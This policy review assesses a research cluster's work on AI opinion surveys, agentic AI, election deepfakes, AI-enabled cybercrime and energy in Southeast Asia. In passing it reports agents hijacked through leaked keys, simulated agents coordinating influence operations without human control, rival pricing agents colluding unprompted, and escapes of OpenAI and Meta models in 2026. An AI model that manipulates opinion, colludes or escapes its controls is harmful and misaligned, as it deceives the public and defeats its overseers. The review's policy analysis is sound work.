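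Cayabyab and Trajano conclude that ethical engagement is "a critical driver" of public support. This is too strong for a correlation, which could also result from how people answer surveys. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others like to present themselves well. Both groups would score high on an ethics scale and also say they support AI research, use and regulation. If the support questions asked for agreement, the tendency to agree could also help explain why the links with familiarity and use were weaker. Cayabyab and Trajano may still be right, but a self-rated scale is weak evidence for their claim.

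Older respondents used AI less but supported regulation more, and age was the strongest demographic predictor of that support. Support also rose with education and income. It therefore comes from at least two different groups, and policymakers shouldn't dismiss it as nervousness among people who don't know the technology.

Cayabyab and Trajano say more than the brief on ASEAN about what binding rules might cover. They suggest that social services, healthcare and law enforcement may need enforceable safeguards, with stricter duties for riskier systems. In high-impact cases, agencies would have to be transparent and accountable and let people contest decisions. They could also publish plain-language impact statements and undergo independent audits. The proposals also include a citizens' advisory panel and an index to track unequal access to AI. This is a sensible starting point for a law, but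 general support for "regulation" doesn't show that the public wants these particular duties.

### What has changed since 2024?

The survey behind all three reports is now old. The cluster published the first report 16 months after collecting the data and the third after two years, which is a long time in AI.

The survey's figures for AI use are probably its most out of date. *Singapore consumers adopt autonomous AI despite trust fears* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the consultancy EY put overall AI use in Singapore at 84%, based on 502 respondents. Tech Edition (2025) covered a Milieu Insight poll of 1,000 people in June 2025, in which 80% used AI tools for personal purposes. *Most Singaporeans Turn To AI Chatbots For Tasks, Not Friendship* (Bernama, 2026) cites an Institute of Policy Studies figure of just over 60% for chatbot use.

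These surveys asked different questions, so their results can't be read as a trend. The research firm Forrester offers a better comparison because it has figures for consecutive years. Its data show that use of generative AI among online adults in Singapore rose from 44% to 49% in 2025, according to CMOtech Asia. That suggests steady growth, but slower than the difference between the cluster's 71% and EY's 84% might imply.

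The mixture of hope and worry seems to have lasted. Blackbox's *SensingSG Q2 2026 Special Report* (2026) found that 63% of Singaporeans thought AI tools had improved their quality of life over the past year, and only 10% thought the tools had made it worse. Scams also remain a leading concern, named by 74% of Forrester's respondents. Ipsos (2026) surveyed Asia-Pacific economies and found that a majority in each used AI tools without always trusting them, from 52% in Australia to 79% in China, with Singapore in between. This complicates the cluster's view that low trust may hold AI back, because many people evidently use AI tools before they trust them.

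Trust in the government's handling of AI also looks durable, although the level measured depends heavily on the question. ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body, cites a survey in which 81% of Singapore respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, against an average of 54% across countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes Southeast Asians as the most trusting of their own governments on AI regulation. But fewer people name the government when they aren't asked about it directly. Only 41% of Forrester's respondents named the national government when asked whom they trusted to manage AI's risks.

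Opinions of the great powers are more likely to have shifted. In an ISEAS survey of 242 professionals and officials in Singapore, confidence that the United States would "do the right thing" for the world fell from 38.1% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to Fulcrum's *Singapore is not buying into Trump 2.0*. The MIT Center for International Studies' *When Singapore starts to worry about Washington* reports that by 2026, 66.3% of the Singapore respondents would choose China over the United States if ASEAN had to align with one of them, up from 47.1% a year earlier. The article interprets this as hedging against Washington. Neither question was about AI, but the cluster would need new data before comparing trust in American and Chinese AI today.

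It would also need new questions. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) reports that, in the previous six months, 15% of its Singapore respondents had used AI that acts on their behalf. Someone who trusts a chatbot to draft an email may not trust an agent to send it, and the cluster's published results from 2024 don't cover that difference.

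## What does the cluster say about AI agents, elections, crime and energy?

On these subjects the cluster mostly publishes warnings and summaries. Its latest warning, from May 2026, is that ASEAN isn't ready for large numbers of AI agents acting together online. The work closest to original research is a tabletop exercise on cybercrime, but the published account gives little detail.

### A social network for agents

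In March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. Trajano and Cayabyab (2026), in *Why Agentic AI Social Networks are a Southeast Asian Concern*, take the purchase as a sign that AI is changing from a tool people operate into software that acts for them. The Lowy Institute had published the same article two days earlier under the title "ASEAN Isn't Yet Ready for the AI Agent Swarm".

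Much of the danger comes from the permissions owners give their agents. An owner may let an agent send messages in the owner's name or start a payment, so anyone who takes control of the agent can do the same. Trajano and Cayabyab cite a breach at Moltbook that exposed 1.5 million authentication keys and identities. Attackers could have used these to make agents extract or delete sensitive data.

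Agents can also cause harm without a break-in. One person could use a swarm (many agents working together) to push a story in several languages and make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. Swarms could also probe computer systems for weaknesses, send phishing messages and coordinate fraud.

Trajano and Cayabyab think Southeast Asia is especially exposed because of its many languages, its racial and religious sensitivities and its cross-border online trade. Many ASEAN states also lack cybersecurity expertise and monitoring, so attackers could work through the weakest. Their concern is reasonable, although they don't compare the region with any other. Having many languages can also protect a region, since a rumour in Thai won't reach most Vietnamese readers until someone translates it, but agents would weaken that protection by making translation easy.

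The evidence of harm so far is weak. Trajano and Cayabyab give a figure only for the breach, and their link for it leads to the website of Vertu, a luxury phone brand. Leaked login keys are a familiar problem and could just as easily affect a social network for humans. Their other example is a religion that agents on Moltbook invented, which they call "trivial but harmful" without saying whom it harmed.

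A Fulcrum article on agents and social media says that evidence of agent-driven propaganda in Southeast Asia "remains limited". It describes an experiment at the University of Southern California in which researchers planted simple agents as influence operators in a simulated version of X. The agents coordinated and amplified one another without human control, and one reasoned openly about boosting its teammates' posts. The simulation showed that agents can do the organising, but not whether real people would believe them or a real platform would catch them.

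### Gaps in the rules

Trajano and Cayabyab point to three gaps. Existing rules were written for human users, so it is unclear who is liable when an agent causes harm. There are no common standards for identifying agents. Platforms like Moltbook operate across so many countries that regulators struggle to hold anyone responsible.

The liability gap is probably narrower than they suggest. In RSIS's annual review, Ang and Trajano write that Indonesian law defines AI as an "electronic agent" and holds the operator liable unless someone can prove that the user was negligent. That rule might be hard to apply to a foreign operator, or to a thousand agents with different owners, and the commentary would have been stronger if they had tried to apply it to these cases.

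Trajano and Cayabyab mainly recommend that regulators focus less on moderating content and more on how companies design agents. They want identity standards, access controls, logs and "embedded liability", a term they don't define. They propose that ASEAN adapt its soft law on AI, cybercrime and online harms, drawing on the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Financial regulators would study agents in payment systems with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Researchers from several regions would test whether humans can stop an agent before it does damage.

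This long list has no order of priority. It is also milder than Trajano's September 2025 brief, because it doesn't recommend that Singapore legislate first. That omission is odd, since voluntary guidelines can't easily make anyone liable.

### What Singapore's framework covers

Singapore already had voluntary guidance on AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote it, and the government published it on 22 January 2026. The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it the first of its kind in the world. IMDA released a new version on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

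IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to assess what an agent can access, how much it can decide on its own and whether anyone can undo its actions. It also asks them to give the agent only the access it needs, require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, test the agent before release, monitor it afterwards and tell users what it can do. IMDA prefers hard limits to written instructions because an agent may stop following a prompt but can't use a blocked tool.

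In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a business automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its AI agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

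The framework contains much of what Trajano and Cayabyab ask for. IMDA says that each agent should have a unique, verifiable identity tied to a person, department or supervising agent, and that organisations should log what agents do. In May it applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls, and advised against using it in its default form in critical systems. Trajano and Cayabyab cite IMDA's warnings about OpenClaw, but give the framework one sentence and don't say which parts ASEAN should adopt.

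The framework does not resolve their larger worries. It is meant for organisations that want to deploy agents responsibly, and fraudsters have no reason to follow it. It lists five kinds of harm: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It does not list disinformation or religious conflict. IMDA tells companies to set out responsibilities in contracts with their suppliers, but these do little for people outside the contract whom an agent harms.

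IMDA also admits that current identity systems work poorly when one agent acts for several people or creates further agents, and that testing gets harder when agents from different organisations interact. Its example is pricing agents at rival companies that monitor each other and settle on higher prices without being told to collude. This is a more concrete economic risk than the "transaction manipulation" in the commentary. In the government's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, MDDI promised separate guidelines for testing agents.

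The commentary is a warning based on news reports and existing policy, with no new data. The escapes of OpenAI and Meta models in the summer of 2026 have since supported its general point by showing that controls on capable AI systems can fail. But they provide little evidence about swarms that fake public opinion, which are a different danger.

### Elections and the Myanmar earthquake

The cluster wrote about the manipulation of opinion well before Moltbook. *AI and Elections* (Trajano and Jalli, 2024), published two days after Indonesia voted on 14 February 2024, drew lessons for Southeast Asia. Nuurrianti Jalli is a communications scholar from outside the cluster. She and Trajano recommend combining technology, AI literacy, lessons from past elections and responsible policy. Their advice is sensible but would suit almost any country. They also commend Singapore for inviting international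 comments on its draft framework for generative AI.

Rayda (2024), in *Indonesia Elections 2024*, described deepfakes from Indonesia's campaign that showed the frontrunner speaking fluent Arabic, a long-dead president praising the incumbent and a political backer scolding a candidate. People shared the clips widely on messaging apps, though free online tools helped to expose them as fakes.

A year later, Trajano and Priamarizki (2025), in *Southeast Asia faces AI influence on elections*, wrote that the Indonesian election had exposed both "actual harms" and "overhyped concerns". That seems right, because a clip's popularity doesn't show that it changed votes. Neither commentary is a study of voters. To find an effect, researchers could interview the same voters before and after a fake circulated, and compare those who saw it with similar people who didn't. Another Fulcrum article calls AI's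 impact on Indonesian voters' perceptions and behaviour "increasingly apparent", but it is much easier to document how campaigns used AI than what voters did as a result.

Governments acted without waiting for such evidence. Singapore's government tabled a bill on 9 September 2024 against digitally manipulated content that misrepresents candidates. Campaigns can also use AI for harmless work such as drafting speeches and fund-raising messages (Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2024), which is a good reason to limit the law to misrepresentation. According to RSIS's review, the Philippines responded to deepfakes around its midterm elections with a resolution requiring transparency about AI in electoral processes. The cluster was right that AI would become a regulatory problem in the region's elections, though it is still unknown whether AI has swung one.

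Trajano also co-wrote a paper with Keith Paolo Catibog Landicho on AI and disinformation after the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar. It is dated 1 May 2025, about five weeks after the quake. That was early enough to record false content while it was fresh, but probably too early to establish whether it had misdirected rescuers or survivors. Dispatch records and interviews with relief teams might show whether it had.

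### AI-enabled crime

The underlying problem is much better documented for crime. Trajano, Ang and Cayabyab (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybercrime, and the Reassessment of Security* that AI makes existing crimes faster, larger and easier to commit, but has not created entirely new ones. Their article introduces the January bulletin's three guest articles.

*Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and the Evolving Cybercrime Landscape in Southeast Asia* (Ojha, 2026) describes how criminals use cloned voices to deceive victims, fabricated identities to get past identity checks, and bots to run "mule" accounts that move stolen money. Online fraud cost East and Southeast Asia an estimated US$18–37 billion in 2023. Himal Ojha, who works for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, says AI or automation now amplifies a "substantial proportion" of this activity but gives no figure, and criminals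 were automating spam long before generative AI. INTERPOL's *Asia and South Pacific Cyber Threat Assessment Report* also describes a rise in AI-enabled deepfake scams, so Ojha seems right that criminals are using AI more, though its share of the losses is unknown.

The cluster and RSIS's Digital Impact Research team ran the tabletop exercise in October 2025 with the University of California, Berkeley, and Fortinet, a cybersecurity company. It seems to have been part of an international series, since IT-Online published Fortinet's description of a project with Berkeley under the same title, and Berkeley hosted a similar exercise in December 2024.

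Only an outline of the scenario is public. In it, a company suffers a breach, and further AI-enabled incidents follow and eventually disrupt essential services. *Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime* (Huang, 2026) describes how officials, infrastructure operators, businesspeople and academics handled the scenario. Helena Yixin Huang works at RSIS but not in the cluster.

Participants wanted to know who was in charge before they discussed technical tools. They were reluctant to name an attacker, partly because attackers can copy another group's methods to shift the blame. They waited for evidence that the attack had spread beyond one organisation or sector before widening the response. AI makes waiting riskier because an attack may spread faster.

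Huang recommends deciding in advance who has authority, and separating the technical investigation from the political decision to name a culprit. She also recommends letting organisations share information early without triggering a public announcement or emergency measures. The advice is useful, but most of it would apply to any fast-moving cyberattack. Huang doesn't report how many people took part or how long decisions took, and she doesn't compare the exercise with an attack that didn't use AI, so it can't confirm her central claim that AI has "compressed decision-making timelines". Running the same scenario at two speeds with different groups would be a fairly easy way to test this. Fortinet has a commercial interest in AI threats looking serious, though the lessons are mostly about organisation and would sell few security products.

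Huang concludes that AI-enabled crime "does not require entirely new policy architectures", and Trajano and colleagues also favour sharpening existing frameworks. In *Australia's Approach to Addressing AI-Enabled Crime*, Fitriani (2026), an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains that Australia has no general law on AI crime. It relies largely on a criminal code from 1995 and on an online safety regulator that can act against harmful material while police investigate. When one man kept distributing deepfake pornography and ignored takedown orders, the regulator took him to court. Parliament later amended the code to cover sexual deepfakes.

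This fits Fong's preference for amending existing laws better than the cluster's case for a new AI statute. The cluster could reply that an unfair automated decision, unlike fraud or hacking, may not break any existing law. That would be a good argument for a narrow statute. Australia's approach also hasn't stopped scams, which cost Australians nearly A$260 million in the first nine months of 2025, though that figure doesn't separate out scams that used AI.

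### Electricity for AI

The May 2026 bulletin covers possible sources of electricity for AI, mostly nuclear power. After the staff's opening article, *Powering the AI Era*, RSIS lists guest articles by Hwang and Lee on data centres and nuclear energy, Conjares on the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, and Zhang on hydropower along the Mekong.

The choice of guests may tilt the discussion towards nuclear power. Hwang, whose 2025 seminar for the cluster was called "Sharing the Vision for Nuclear Energy in the New AI Era", comes from the KEPCO International Nuclear Graduate School. The school is linked to South Korea's state-controlled power company, which builds reactors. People in the industry know a great deal about reactors, but a specialist in solar power or electricity grids would have added balance.

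The biggest difficulty for Southeast Asia is that a country new to nuclear power usually needs more than a decade to train staff, set up a regulator and finish a reactor, while companies can build a data centre in two or three years. Using the existing Bataan plant may not be much faster, because it was finished in the 1980s and has never supplied electricity. Nuclear power might serve data centres in the late 2030s, but those opening now will need another source of electricity.

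Fusion is even further away. Chew cites studies estimating that a one-gigawatt fusion reactor would use about 55 kg of tritium a year, nearly three times the world's current stock. Commercial reactors are supposed to breed their own tritium, but Chew says this remains hypothetical.

Singapore's licensing law of October 2026 suggests the bulletin was right to treat data centres as a policy problem. But licensing doesn't increase the supply of electricity, and it is too early to judge the case for nuclear power.
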